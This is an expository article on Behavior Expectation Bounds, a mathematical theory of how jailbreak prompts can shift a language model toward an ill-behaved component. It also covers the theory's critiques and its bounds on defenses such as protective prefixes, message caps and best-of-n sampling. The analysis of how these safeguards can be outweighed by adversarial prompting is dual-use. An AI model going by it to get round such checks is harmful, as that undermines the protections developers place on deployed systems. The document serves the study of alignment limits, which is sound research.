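# Behavior Expectation Bounds: Yotam Wolf and colleagues' formal theory of the limits of language model alignment

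## How the framework defines alignment and splits a model in two

Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB) is a mathematical framework for studying how far training can keep a large language model from behaving badly. A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then tune it to give helpful and harmless answers. Researchers call this tuning alignment. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model toward answers that people prefer. BEB provides a numerical measure of how aligned the model is, treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, and includes theorems about how the text a user types can affect that blend.

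Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and Amnon Shashua of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yoav Levine of the company AI21 Labs published the framework in April 2023, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Users kept finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that brought back behavior OpenAI had tried to train out of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to know whether these were fixable defects or something deeper. In slides on the paper, they phrased the question as "Can language models always be misaligned via prompts?" and added a second one about how long such a prompt has to be.

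Both questions concern a model with fixed weights, the numbers that training sets. Once training ends, a user can affect the model's behavior only through the prompt. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) revised the theory for the machine learning conference ICML, with Oshri Avnery as a fifth author. Their answer is yes, under stated conditions, as long as the bad behavior still has a nonzero probability after tuning.

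### A model as a distribution over text

In this theory, a language model is a probability distribution P that assigns a probability to every possible string of text. Working models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines such a model as a conditional distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. The two descriptions are equivalent because multiplying these conditional probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string.

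Prompting is then conditioning. If s is the prompt, y a possible answer, and s ⊕ y the two joined together, the probability of the answer is

P(y | s) = P(s ⊕ y) / P(s).

The prompt s leaves the model itself unchanged. It selects the texts that begin with s from all those that P could produce, and the model draws its answer from their continuations. A sentence that almost never opens a text may be quite likely after the right beginning, so a very low probability of bad behavior in the unprompted model is less reassuring than it sounds.

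The theory also needs a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw text from one distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to that text, and average over many draws:

D(P− ‖ P+) = average of log [P−(s) / P+(s)], for s drawn from P−.

Suppose the world contains only two sentences, one rude and one polite. An ill-tempered writer uses each half the time, while a courteous writer uses the rude one once in a hundred times. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.61 for text from the ill-tempered writer and about 0.64 for text from the courteous one. The first is larger because a rude sentence is 50 times as likely to come from the ill-tempered writer, while a polite sentence is only about twice as likely to come from the courteous one. The main proofs use the divergence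 for text from the ill-behaved side because the prompts in those proofs are built from such text.

### Alignment as an average score

The framework judges a model's behavior by scoring individual texts. A behavior scoring function, B, gives every text a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behavior, such as politeness, helpfulness or honesty. Each behavior has its own B, and the theory has no overall score for goodness. The first figure in the 2023 paper plots four sentences by politeness and helpfulness. "Are you an idiot? You have to see a doctor ASAP." is helpful but rude, while "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking" is polite but unhelpful. A courteous warning about fire near explosives scores well on both behaviors, and a flat declaration of not caring scores badly on both.

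The behavior expectation is the average of these scores over the sentences that the model produces. It comes in two versions, one for the model without a prompt and one for the model after a prompt s:

B_P = average of B(y), for y drawn from P

B_P(s) = average of B(y), for y drawn from P(· | s)

A model is aligned on a behavior such as politeness if this average, B_P, is close to +1. Alignment methods are meant to raise B_P on the behaviors the developer cares about. People test models in a similar way in practice. Wolf and colleagues cite a 2022 collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which has hundreds of positive and negative examples for each of more than 100 behaviors.

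This notion of alignment is also thin, because B scores only text. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the same strings are equivalent under this definition, whatever happens inside them, so the definition ignores intentions and goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that good behavior in an evaluation only narrows the possibilities to a class of models that would all have passed, some of which may behave differently outside the test. BEB deals with part of this problem, because B_P(s) is defined for every prompt and a high unprompted score implies nothing about the prompted ones. But because BEB considers only outputs, it cannot distinguish a model with a bad aim from one that merely continues a bad text.

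Behavior expectation, B_P, is also the wrong measure for someone worried about rare disasters, because it is an average. A model whose every sentence scores 0.96 has the same behavior expectation as one that scores +1 on 98 sentences out of 100 and −1 on the other two. Since the scale stops at −1, one catastrophic sentence in a million lowers the average by at most two millionths.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They judge the model by its next sentence, so the score misses harm that builds up over a long answer in which each sentence is innocent. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change the theory's numerical values but not its structure. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, though they concede that real scoring is ambiguous and that some behaviors are hard to define. The formula makes a further simplification by applying B to the answer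 without the question, so "Yes, of course" gets the same politeness score and the same harmlessness score whatever the user has asked for.

### The split and how a prompt moves it

The second idea of the framework is that the distribution P is a mixture, and the simplest argument for this starts from the training data. A model learns from many sources; the slides mention GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia. Let source i have its own distribution P_i and make up a share w_i of the data, with the shares adding up to one. A model that has learned the whole collection well is then roughly

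P = w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2 + … + w_n P_n.

Now choose a behavior and sort the sources into an ill-behaved group and the rest. Call the total share of the ill-behaved group α. Average the sources in that group, each in proportion to its share, and call the result P−, the ill-behaved component. The same averaging over the remaining sources gives P+, the well-behaved component, and the long sum becomes

P = αP− + (1−α)P+.

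The model's behavior score is the weighted average of its two components' scores, B_P = αB_P− + (1−α)B_P+, so it always lies between them. The weight α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved component, meaning its share before the model receives a prompt. How sources are divided between the components depends on the behavior being scored. For example, a forum of brusque experts belongs to P− for politeness but to P+ for helpfulness.

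Splitting a model into two components doesn't by itself prove anything about prompts. One could split any P into two identical copies of itself, and no prompt would favor one copy over the other. The theorems also require that the components stay distinguishable as text accumulates and that P− keeps a negative score after every prompt. Critics have disputed whether real models split in this way. Interpreting the components as sources of text also fits a pretrained model better than one tuned with RLHF, which reshapes the distribution in a way that no collection of documents describes. Wolf and colleagues apply the split to both.

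BEB's argument depends largely on the fact that its mixture covers whole sequences of text. It is as if a weighted coin were tossed once, before the first word, and the entire text then came from one component. This matches the picture of the training data, in which each document comes from a single source. Anyone who reads the first half of such a text can make a good guess at how the coin fell, and a model that predicts text accurately has to make the same inference. If the coin were instead tossed before every sentence, a reader could learn nothing about the next toss from the earlier sentences, and the chance of a nasty sentence would stay at α.

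The size of the effect follows from the definition of conditioning. Write out the probability of the prompt followed by an answer, and divide by the probability of the prompt. The result is again a mixture of the two components, each now conditioned on s, but with a new weight w for P− in place of α. In the form of odds,

w / (1−w) = α / (1−α) × P−(s) / P+(s).

By Bayes' rule, the odds favoring the ill-behaved component over the well-behaved one after the prompt equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability under the first to its probability under the second. The prompt affects the odds only through this ratio, so it can have a tiny probability under both components, as any long text does.

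Suppose a model's ill-behaved component, P−, has weight α = 0.01 and scores −0.9, while its well-behaved component scores 0.98. Without a prompt, the behavior expectation is 0.01 × (−0.9) + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.96, so the model looks well aligned. A prompt that is 1,000 times more likely under P− than under the well-behaved component raises the odds of P− from 1:99 to about 10:1. The weight of P− rises to about 0.91, and the behavior expectation drops to about −0.73.

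| P−(s) / P+(s) | Weight of P− | Behavior expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no prompt) | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | −0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | −0.88 |

The example assumes that the components' scores stay the same after the prompt. They can change, because P− is itself a mixture of sources and the prompt also changes the weights of those sources. The theory therefore requires that the score of P− never exceed a ceiling, γ, whatever the prompt.

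Ratios multiply from sentence to sentence, so if each sentence of a prompt is ten times more likely under P− than under P+, given the sentences before it, three sentences reach the factor of 1,000. Tuning that cuts α from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the bad behavior a hundred times rarer in the unprompted model, but two more such sentences make up the difference. The main theorem turns this arithmetic into a general guarantee. Text that is more likely under P+ lowers the weight of the ill-behaved component, so a developer can gain some protection by placing well-behaved text before the user's.

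### Where the idea came from

Andreas had already described language models in similar terms and illustrated the idea with a small experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, who is one of three types. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network on them without labeling the authors. Halfway through an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set that internal state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not represent its toy world consistently, but it could continue an article in the manner of any type of author. Andreas warned that real models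 infer such things about authors much less cleanly.

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, applied the picture to chatbots. The post treats a model as a superposition of characters whose weights the prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way. It describes each character by signed trait scores, such as polite at +0.8, much like scores under B. Nardo conjectured that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite character easier to elicit. The argument is informal, and BEB can be read as an attempt to test how much of the picture holds under exact definitions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) still use the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, which describes an AI assistant as one of many characters that a model learns to simulate. They credit Andreas among others, and say they do not know how complete this account is.

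BEB takes its method of proof from an earlier theory of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua, three of BEB's four authors, published that theory a month before the BEB paper, in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They modeled the training data as a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that, under assumptions that include a minimum prior weight for every task, a modest number of examples is enough to shift the mixture toward the right task without changing the model's weights. On this account, the prompt identifies a task that the model has already learned and teaches it little that is new. BEB replaces the useful task with an ill-behaved component. If that is right, susceptibility to bad prompts and the ability to learn from good ones rest on the same mechanism, and a developer can't simply remove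 one and keep the other.

Some evidence now suggests that real models follow an odds update of this shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula, for a target persona and its complement, to the yes-or-no answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, after prompts with up to 128 examples. Averaged over five personas, the predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data. This fit concerns the shape of the response and does not show that the model literally contains two components. The formula also needed a correction because the weight of evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Later examples therefore counted for less than early ones, while the arithmetic above counts every sentence equally.

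## The first version of 2023 and the objections to its assumptions

BEB's main theorem requires the two components to stay distinguishable and P− to stay bad. Most criticism of the April 2023 version concerns whether a real language model could meet these requirements.

### The definitions of April 2023

Wolf and colleagues first defined when prompts can misalign a model. For a number γ with −1 ≤ γ < 0, a model is γ-prompt-misalignable on a behavior B if, for every ε > 0, some prompt s brings the behavior expectation B_P(s) below γ + ε. A user can then bring the model's average score as close to γ as they like, or below it.

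Another definition concerns how well further text separates the two components. P− is β-distinguishable from P+ if, for every prompt s₀,

average of log [P−(s | s₀) / P+(s | s₀)] > β, for s drawn from P−(· | s₀).

This is the KL divergence again, now with both components conditioned on the same prompt. The definition is very demanding because the condition must hold for every prompt. Suppose the behavior is politeness and the prompt is the first half of a multiplication table. A rude writer and a polite one would continue the table the same way, so the next line is no evidence of who is writing, and the average log-ratio is close to zero. Read literally, the definition is not met if even one such prompt exists.

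A behavior B is α,β,γ-distinguishable in the model P if these conditions hold together:

- P = αP− + (1−α)P+ for some α above zero.
- P− is β-distinguishable from P+.
- sup B_P−(s) ≤ γ, where sup is the least upper bound over all prompts s.

The main theorem is that a model meeting all of the assumptions is γ-prompt-misalignable, and that the prompt length guaranteed to be enough depends on log(1/α), log(1/ε) and 1/β.

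The sup condition requires the ill-behaved component to stay bad after any prompt, which is a strong assumption about any realistic source of text. Suppose P− is a forum where 95% of threads are hostile throughout and score −0.9, while the other 5% are friendly throughout and score +0.9. Without a prompt, the forum's average score is −0.81. Now suppose the prompt is an opening that is 1,000 times as likely in a friendly thread as in a hostile one. The odds update used in the theorem also applies within P−, so the friendly threads' share rises to 98% and the average score to about +0.87. The forum therefore violates the condition for every negative γ.

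One could move the friendly threads into P+, but Wolf and colleagues' recipe for building P− doesn't do this. It collects every component whose unprompted score is below γ, so it would include the whole forum, and it controls only the unprompted score of the result. However, their proof uses the ceiling γ only at the misaligning prompt. The forum is still hostile after a long hostile prompt, so a weaker condition limited to such prompts would be enough for the theorem.

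### Many personas

The 2023 version also has a theorem, which the 2024 version omits, about models with more than two components. The theorem treats each component as a separate persona with its own share w, instead of sorting the components into two groups. Wolf and colleagues wanted to explain a common type of jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to play a malicious character and gets the bad behavior as a side effect.

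With two components, text that favors one counts against the other, but with more, a single prompt has to favor the chosen persona over every rival at once, and text that does this for one rival may not do it for another. The proof therefore requires that, for any given rival, nearly all long texts by the chosen persona favor it over that rival. Wolf and colleagues tracked M_n, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the chosen persona and a rival give to the first n sentences. They assumed that, whatever values M has taken so far, the next sentence drawn from the chosen persona raises it by more than β on average. This condition comes from the theory of martingales, which studies random sequences through their expected next step. They also assumed that no single sentence changes M by more than a constant c.

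Under these assumptions, a standard result called Azuma's inequality shows that M is very unlikely to fall far behind its expected growth. The proof adds up the small chance of failure against each rival, and once the total is below one, at least one text must beat them all.

For a persona with share w and distinctiveness β, one part of the guaranteed prompt length grows as log(1/w)/β. Because this part grows only logarithmically as the persona gets rarer, high distinctiveness can offset a much smaller share. For a general bad component with a share of 0.01 and β = 0.5, this part is about 9 sentences. For a persona that is a hundred times rarer but has β = 2, it is about 5. Wolf and colleagues concluded from this that evoking a malicious character can take less text than evoking the bad behavior directly, if distinctiveness grows fast enough as personas get rarer.

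The comparison leaves out the other part of the bound, which is 32 × (c/β)² × log(number of personas). Since c always exceeds β, this part is more than 147 sentences for 100 personas, and about 590 if c is twice β. The theorem only gives a sufficient length, so shorter prompts may well work. But a guarantee that starts at 147 sentences is weak support for an explanation of jailbreaks that fit in a paragraph, and the 2023 paper contains no measurements of w, β or c.

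### A counterexample that fails

In an online discussion of the first version, one critic proposed a counterexample to the main theorem. The model in it can produce three sentences, x, y and z, of which only z is bad. It produces x with probability 0.8, with or without a prompt. The rest of the time, it produces z if there is no prompt and y if there is one. The behavior expectation is therefore 0.6 without a prompt and +1 after any prompt, so no prompt can misalign this model.

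The critic split it into a P+ that always produces x and a P−, with weight 0.2, that produces everything else. Because the two never produce the same sentence, the KL divergence between them is infinite and so exceeds any β. P− also scores −1 when there is no prompt. The theorem would be false if it required only these two conditions.

But the ceiling on P− has to hold after every prompt, and this P− scores +1 after any nonempty prompt. The critic had thought the condition required only that some prompt make P− bad, and accepted another reader's correction. The example is also flawed because BEB needs a mixture over whole texts, and the proposed components add up to the model only for the first sentence. The model produces x followed by y with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but both components give that sequence probability zero.

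The critic still found the theorem uninformative, arguing that if bad behavior always remains possible and a user can always supply more evidence for it, enough evidence will obviously make it likely. This describes the proof fairly. The theorem does add a rate, since a user needs only a constant number of extra sentences to elicit bad behavior from a model whose bad component is a thousand times rarer. Whether that rate matters for any actual model depends entirely on the theorem's conditions.

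### When "finite probability" is not enough

A more serious objection from the same discussion is that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. In their introduction, Wolf and colleagues say informally that if a model has a "finite probability of exhibiting negative behavior", meaning a probability above zero, some prompt makes it exhibit that behavior with probability 1. The formal theorem concludes only that some prompt brings the model's score near γ. If γ is −0.2 and every sentence scores −1 or +1, a model with that score still writes 40% good sentences. The theorem also assumes that an ill-behaved component has a weight α above zero, which is a much stronger requirement than that bad sentences sometimes occur.

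Suppose the model that tosses a new coin before every sentence writes a bad sentence with probability 0.1 each time. It ignores its prompt, but bad behavior has positive probability. If this model contained a component with weight α that writes only bad sentences, the whole model would produce n bad sentences in a row with probability at least α, for every n. The true probability is 0.1ⁿ, which is one in a million for six sentences and shrinks toward zero as n grows, so α cannot be above zero.

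The sup condition requires only a negative average, so P− may write some good sentences, but the split still fails. If sentences score −1 or +1, P− writes a bad one more than half the time after every prompt, so a long enough text will almost certainly contain more bad sentences than good ones. The probability that at least half of 100 sentences from the prompt-ignoring model are bad is below 10⁻²⁰, and it keeps falling for longer texts, so α would again have to be zero. This model doesn't meet the formal theorem's conditions and so doesn't contradict it, but the informal version is false for this model.

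The mixture assumption can be put as a single inequality. A distribution P− can be a component of P with weight α exactly when

αP−(s) ≤ P(s) for every text s,

because otherwise P+ would need a negative probability somewhere. Taking logarithms, the model may find a text less likely than P− does by at most log(1/α) in total, however long the text is. For α = 0.01 the allowance is about 4.6. A model that fits the assumption may be surprised by the first few bad sentences, but it has to catch on and then predict the rest almost as well as P− would. The prompt-ignoring model never catches on. Compared with a writer who produces only bad sentences, it falls behind by log 10, or 2.3, with each sentence, and uses up the whole allowance in two.

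A model can also break the assumption by changing character partway through a text. Suppose a model writes each sentence as either a hostile character, whose sentences are all bad, or a courteous one, whose sentences are all good. It starts hostile with probability 0.1. After a hostile sentence it stays hostile with probability 0.8, and after a courteous one it turns hostile with probability 0.1. In the long run only a third of its sentences are bad, so it has no component that stays bad on average after every prompt.

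The table compares these two models with a true mixture. In the mixture, a hostile writer with weight 1/11 writes a bad sentence 90% of the time, and a courteous writer does so 2% of the time. All three models start with the same 10% chance of a bad sentence.

| Behavior expectation | True mixture | Ignores its prompt | Switches character |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After 1 bad sentence | −0.48 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
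| After 5 bad sentences | −0.80 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| After 5 bad sentences and 1 good one | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Nobody could tell these models apart by the first sentences they write without a prompt. BEB's theorem doesn't cover the switching model, yet a single bad sentence is enough to misalign it. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so the objection doesn't show that a model that fails them is hard to misalign.

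The mixture and the switching model differ mainly in how they recover. Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if c limits the effect of each sentence, a model misaligned by their kind of prompt scores below γ/2 until the conversation has added text in proportion to the prompt's length. The switching model recovers after one good sentence. One could therefore check this consequence of the mixture assumption in a real chatbot.

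### The replies in the later version

The first version left the plausibility of its assumptions to future work. In Appendix A.1 of the 2024 version, Wolf and colleagues defended the mixture by pointing to the sources of the training data. They also stated explicitly that the mixture applies to whole texts, which excludes the prompt-ignoring model.

The argument from sources establishes an α above zero, as long as some sources are ill-behaved. How bad P− is, and whether it stays bad, depends on how the behavior is spread over the data. The argument is plausible for behavior such as hostility, which often runs through a whole thread. Factual errors, however, tend to be scattered through otherwise sound documents. If every source contained errors at the same rate, sorting by source would yield two components with the same score, and neither would be the P− that the theorem needs. The argument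 also does not establish the sup condition, which the 2024 version keeps.

Wolf and colleagues also changed the abstract, where they now state that their central result holds "within the limits of this framework". This makes the sentence accurate, but readers will understand it correctly only if they know that, in the framework, a behavior with "finite probability" has to come from a component with positive weight.

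Appendix K offers experimental support. Wolf and colleagues took 500 desired and 500 undesired statements for each behavior from the collection by Perez and colleagues and fed them to Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each statement and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to find a boundary between the desired and undesired groups. Over 100 behaviors, its accuracy averaged 95.2% on the smaller model and 95.6% on the larger. On the smaller model, it was 99.3% for agreeableness and 93.2% for the desire to acquire power. The original prompts were yes-or-no questions, a format that could itself create clusters, so the researchers used only the statements.

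These results show that the models' internal states differ between the two kinds of text. A model needs some such difference to respond to the text as a mixture would. But the difference could have no effect on the model's output, or the model could respond to it and then start behaving differently a sentence later.

To get from clusters to a mixture, Wolf and colleagues split the internal vector into a negative part and a remainder, so each possible next token's score became a sum x + y, with y from the negative part. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, e^x · e^y, which doesn't separate into a good and a bad term. They therefore expanded the exponential as an infinite series and assigned the terms containing only y to P− and all other terms, including those that mix x and y, to P+. They argued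 that the share of P− is not negligible for bad tokens if x is small enough compared with y.

The split in Appendix K applies only to next-token probabilities after one fixed prompt. The terms assigned to P− add up to e^y − 1, which is negative whenever y is negative, so they don't always form a probability distribution. More importantly, nothing connects the split at one token with the split at the next. The prompt-ignoring model has a perfect local split before every sentence, 0.1 bad and 0.9 good, and no prompt can change it. Appendix K therefore gives no evidence that the inequality αP−(s) ≤ P(s) holds over long texts, which the theorem needs. In their discussion, Wolf and colleagues call the mixture intuitive and leave to future work whether real models decompose in this way.

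## The definitions and theorems of the 2024 version

The ICML version keeps the mixture and the ceiling γ on the ill-behaved component. It weakens the distinguishability condition, because a half-finished multiplication table could violate the original one. It also gives explicit prompt lengths where the 2023 version mostly gave orders of growth.

### The revised conditions

In the new definition, P− is β-distinguishable from P+ if, for every n ≥ 0,

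average of D(P−(· | s) ‖ P+(· | s)) > β, for s made of n sentences drawn from P−.

Here D is the KL divergence for the next sentence. The 2023 definition required this divergence to exceed β after every prompt, but the 2024 definition requires it to exceed β only on average over text that P− would produce. Suppose 5% of the texts in P− are multiplication tables, which both components continue identically, and the divergence is 8 after all other text. The average is then 7.6, so P− meets the new definition with β = 7.5, though it fails the old one for every positive β. The case n = 0 is the empty prompt, which the proof needs because the first sentence of a misaligning prompt has nothing before it.

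Some of the theorems need further conditions. P− is σ-similar to P+ if, after any opening, the variance of the log-ratio over the next n sentences drawn from P− stays below nσ². This bound grows linearly with n, as the variance would if the sentences were independent. It replaces the 2023 constant c, which limited the effect of every single sentence. P− is β-prompt-distinguishable from P+ if it remains β-distinguishable after every opening that ends in an ill-behaved sentence. This partly restores the earlier requirement that distinguishability hold after every prompt, but the ill-behaved sentence ensures that the text already involves the behavior in question.

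### The main theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns a model P = αP− + (1−α)P+ in which P− is β-distinguishable from P+ and never scores above γ. For every ε > 0, some prompt of length

N = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

brings the behavior expectation below γ + ε. The length is in sentences, rounded up, and the logarithms are natural. In adapting the in-context learning proof, Wolf and colleagues dropped its assumption that successive pieces of text are nearly independent. Their proof takes four steps.

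1. The log-ratio of a whole text, log [P−(s) / P+(s)], is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences, each taken given the sentences before it. For text drawn from P−, the average of each term is the quantity in the definition of β-distinguishability, so it exceeds β. Averages add up even when the sentences depend on one another, and the average log-ratio over n sentences therefore exceeds βn.
2. If the average exceeds βn, at least one text must exceed it too. So there is a text s of n sentences with P−(s) / P+(s) > e^(βn).
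3. Use this text as the prompt. The odds update multiplies the odds of P− by more than e^(βn), and the weight left to P+, 1 − w, is then below e^(−βn)/α.
4. The model's score is wB_P−(s) + (1−w)B_P+(s). The first score is at most γ and the second at most +1, so the total is at most γ + 2(1−w). At n = N, the weight 1 − w is below ε/4, which puts the score below γ + ε/2.

The last step leaves some slack, and log 2 would do in place of log 4.

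Suppose a model has log 1/α = 18, so that the prior weight of P− is about one in 66 million, with β = 6 and ε = 0.1. Later measurements suggest these magnitudes are plausible. The bound is then (18 + 2.30 + 1.39)/6, or about 3.6 sentences, which rounds up to four. The table follows such a prompt, assuming that every sentence is exactly e⁶ (about 403) times more likely under P− than under P+, and that P− always scores −0.8 and P+ always scores +1.

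| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of P− | Behavior expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000015 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.000006 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.998 | −0.80 |

The score falls along an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is at log(1/α)/β, which is three sentences here. Someone who tried only the first two sentences would see almost no change.

Making P− ten times rarer adds log(10)/6, or 0.38 sentences, to the bound. To double the bound, a developer would have to make P− another 2.6 billion times rarer or halve β. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues conjectured that RLHF lowers α but also raises β. If tuning made P− a million times rarer and doubled β to 12, the bound would drop from 3.6 sentences to 3.0, even though the model would be better aligned.

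Wolf and colleagues support the conjecture by arguing that tuning teaches a model to separate desired from undesired sentences. If a sentence was more likely under P+ before tuning and is more likely under P− afterward, its contribution to the KL divergence changes from negative to positive. But the divergence is a sum over all sentences, and the argument doesn't rule out opposite changes in the contributions of the others. In the 2024 version, they still call the claim an open conjecture.

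Theorem 1 guarantees only one misaligning text of the stated length, because a few extreme texts could account for an average above βn. Theorem 5, in an appendix, adds the assumption that P− is σ-similar to P+. The average log-ratio then grows in proportion to n, while its typical spread grows only as √n, so most long texts from P− have log-ratios close to the average. A random text from P− misaligns the model with probability at least 1 − δ once it is longer than both 2N and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. In the example, with σ half of β and δ = 0.1, those lengths are 7.2 and 10, so a random text of 11 sentences from P− would misalign the model with probability at least 0.9. However, a user has no direct access to P−, and the theorem gives no method for sampling from it.

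### Prefixes, conversations and best-of-n sampling

Theorem 2 covers a developer's protective prefix, s₀, drawn at random from P+. It assumes that P− is β-prompt-distinguishable from P+, and it also needs limits on how strongly well-behaved text counts against P−. The divergence for text from P+ must stay below some β′ on average, and P+ must be σ-similar to P−. Finally, every ill-behaved sentence must be less likely under P+ than under P−. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of prefix, some misaligning prompt then has length

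N + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1,

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the prefix. The second term is the text needed to cancel a typical prefix, and the square root allows for an unusually effective one. The extra sentence is an ill-behaved one that opens the prompt, since prompt-distinguishability applies only after such a sentence. For a prefix of ten sentences, with β′/β = 1.5, σ/β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 3.6 to 24.6 sentences. A fixed prefix shifts the odds by a finite amount, and a user who can keep adding evidence for P− can eventually cancel it.

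But developers don't pick prefixes at random, and a carefully chosen one may favor P+ far more strongly than a typical sample. Theorem 2 allows for such exceptions with probability δ. Its bound is tighter than the 2023 one because it doesn't have to hold for every prefix. The corresponding 2023 theorem relied on c, which made it hold for every prefix but required c/β sentences of prompt for each sentence of prefix.

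In a conversation, the model's own replies act like further pieces of prefix. A refusal is well-behaved text, and once it is in the context it lowers the weight of P−. Theorem 3 requires the limit β′ to hold after ill-behaved openings as well. For n exchanges with replies a₁ to aₙ, it bounds the total length of the user's messages by

N + n + the sum over replies of [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)].

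The n under the square root keeps the total chance of failure across all replies below δ. With five replies of two sentences each and the same ratios as before, the bound is about 49 sentences, or just under ten per message. The proof counts every reply as evidence for P+. But once the prompt has made P− dominant, replies tend to come from P− and help the user, who may therefore need far fewer sentences.

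Capping messages at four sentences would not help in this example, because Theorem 1 already guarantees a misaligning prompt of that length. With a cap of three, neither theorem would guarantee misalignment, however long the conversation, though this would not prove the model safe. The guarantee fails because each message after the first has to open with a bad sentence, which leaves two that count toward the guarantee, while each two-sentence reply could undo the effect of three.

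Another defense is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score under B. Theorem 4 adds log(n)/β to the bound, so choosing the best of 100 answers adds 0.77 sentences in the example. A single answer from P+ may be enough to prevent a bad output, so the prompt has to make all n answers come from P−. The chance that at least one comes from P+ is at most n(1−w). To keep this chance as low as before, the prompt must make 1−w, the weight of P+, n times smaller, which takes log n more evidence.

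The proof has a gap because it treats the best of n answers from P− as an ordinary answer from P−. In the true mixture discussed earlier, a hostile writer produces a bad sentence 90% of the time and so scores −0.8 after every prompt. This mixture meets the conditions of Theorem 1. But if the hostile writer produces all 100 answers, the chance that every one is bad is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the selected answer is almost always good, whatever the prompt. Seven answers are enough to bring the selected answer's average score above zero.

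Theorem 4 is therefore false as stated. It becomes true if γ limits the average score of the best of n answers from P−, instead of the score of a single answer, and the extra length is then log(n)/β as claimed. But the ill-behaved component P− meets this condition only if it almost never produces a good answer. If P− behaves badly often but not always, an accurate scorer protects much more than Theorem 4 implies.

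### What the prompt length does and does not bound

In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues concluded from Theorem 1 that "limiting the interaction length can be used as a measure of safety". In the discussion section of the 2024 version, they suggest more cautiously that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". Neither claim follows from the theorem, because N is an upper bound on the length of the shortest misaligning prompt. In the appendix on limitations, they acknowledge that misaligning prompts shorter than N may exist.

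Misaligning prompts can be much shorter than the bound. Suppose one odd sentence makes up 1% of the openings that P− produces and is e²⁵ times more likely under P− than under P+. It adds only 0.25 to the average log-ratio, so it hardly affects β. Yet this sentence alone would misalign the example model, for which the bound is 3.6 sentences. If P− were ten times rarer, the bound would be longer, but the same sentence would still work.

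A guardrail needs a lower bound on prompt length, which the 2023 constant c provides. If no sentence can change the log-ratio by more than c, then P− cannot reach half of the total weight in fewer than log((1−α)/α)/c sentences. As long as P+ stays well behaved after every prompt, any shorter prompt leaves most of the weight on good behavior. But in a revised preprint, Wolf and colleagues estimate c at roughly ten times β for LLaMA models. With β = 6, c is about 60 and the lower bound is 0.3 sentences, which rules out no actual prompt. σ-similarity provides no such bound, because it limits the variance only over text drawn at random, and an attacker looks for exceptional text.

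### When the evidence dries up

β-distinguishability requires evidence for P− to keep arriving at a steady average rate. In Appendix I, Wolf and colleagues relax this. The divergence after k sentences need only exceed β/k^η, for some exponent η from 0 up to but not including 1, so it may shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. After n sentences the total is still at least about βn^(1−η), which grows without limit, and some text will eventually reach any ratio the proof calls for.

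The prompts get longer, though. With η = 1/2, the required length is squared, so the bound in the example rises from 3.6 to about 13 sentences, and a tenfold cut in α adds about three sentences instead of 0.38. At η = 1, the total still grows without limit, but only as fast as log n, and the required length becomes a power of 1/α.

If the exponent is above 1, the sum converges. For example, if the divergence after k sentences is exactly 6/k², the total over all later sentences never exceeds 9.9, but the example requires 21.7. Step 1 of the proof then fails because the average log-ratio stops growing before P− can dominate.

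The model may still misbehave in this case because of the ceiling on P−. The mixture inequality implies that a model containing P− with weight α predicts text from P− worse than P− does by at most log(1/α) in total. Over n sentences, the divergence between P− and the whole model must therefore be at most log(1/α)/n at some point. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far two averages can differ when the divergence is small, then puts the model's score within √(2 log(1/α)/n) of the score of P−, which is at most γ after every prompt. So the mixture and the ceiling make the model γ-prompt-misalignable without any distinguishability, though the guaranteed length in the example is about 3,600 sentences instead of 3.6. If P− and P+ become indistinguishable after such a prompt, then P+ is also ill-behaved, so the model misbehaves whichever component dominates.

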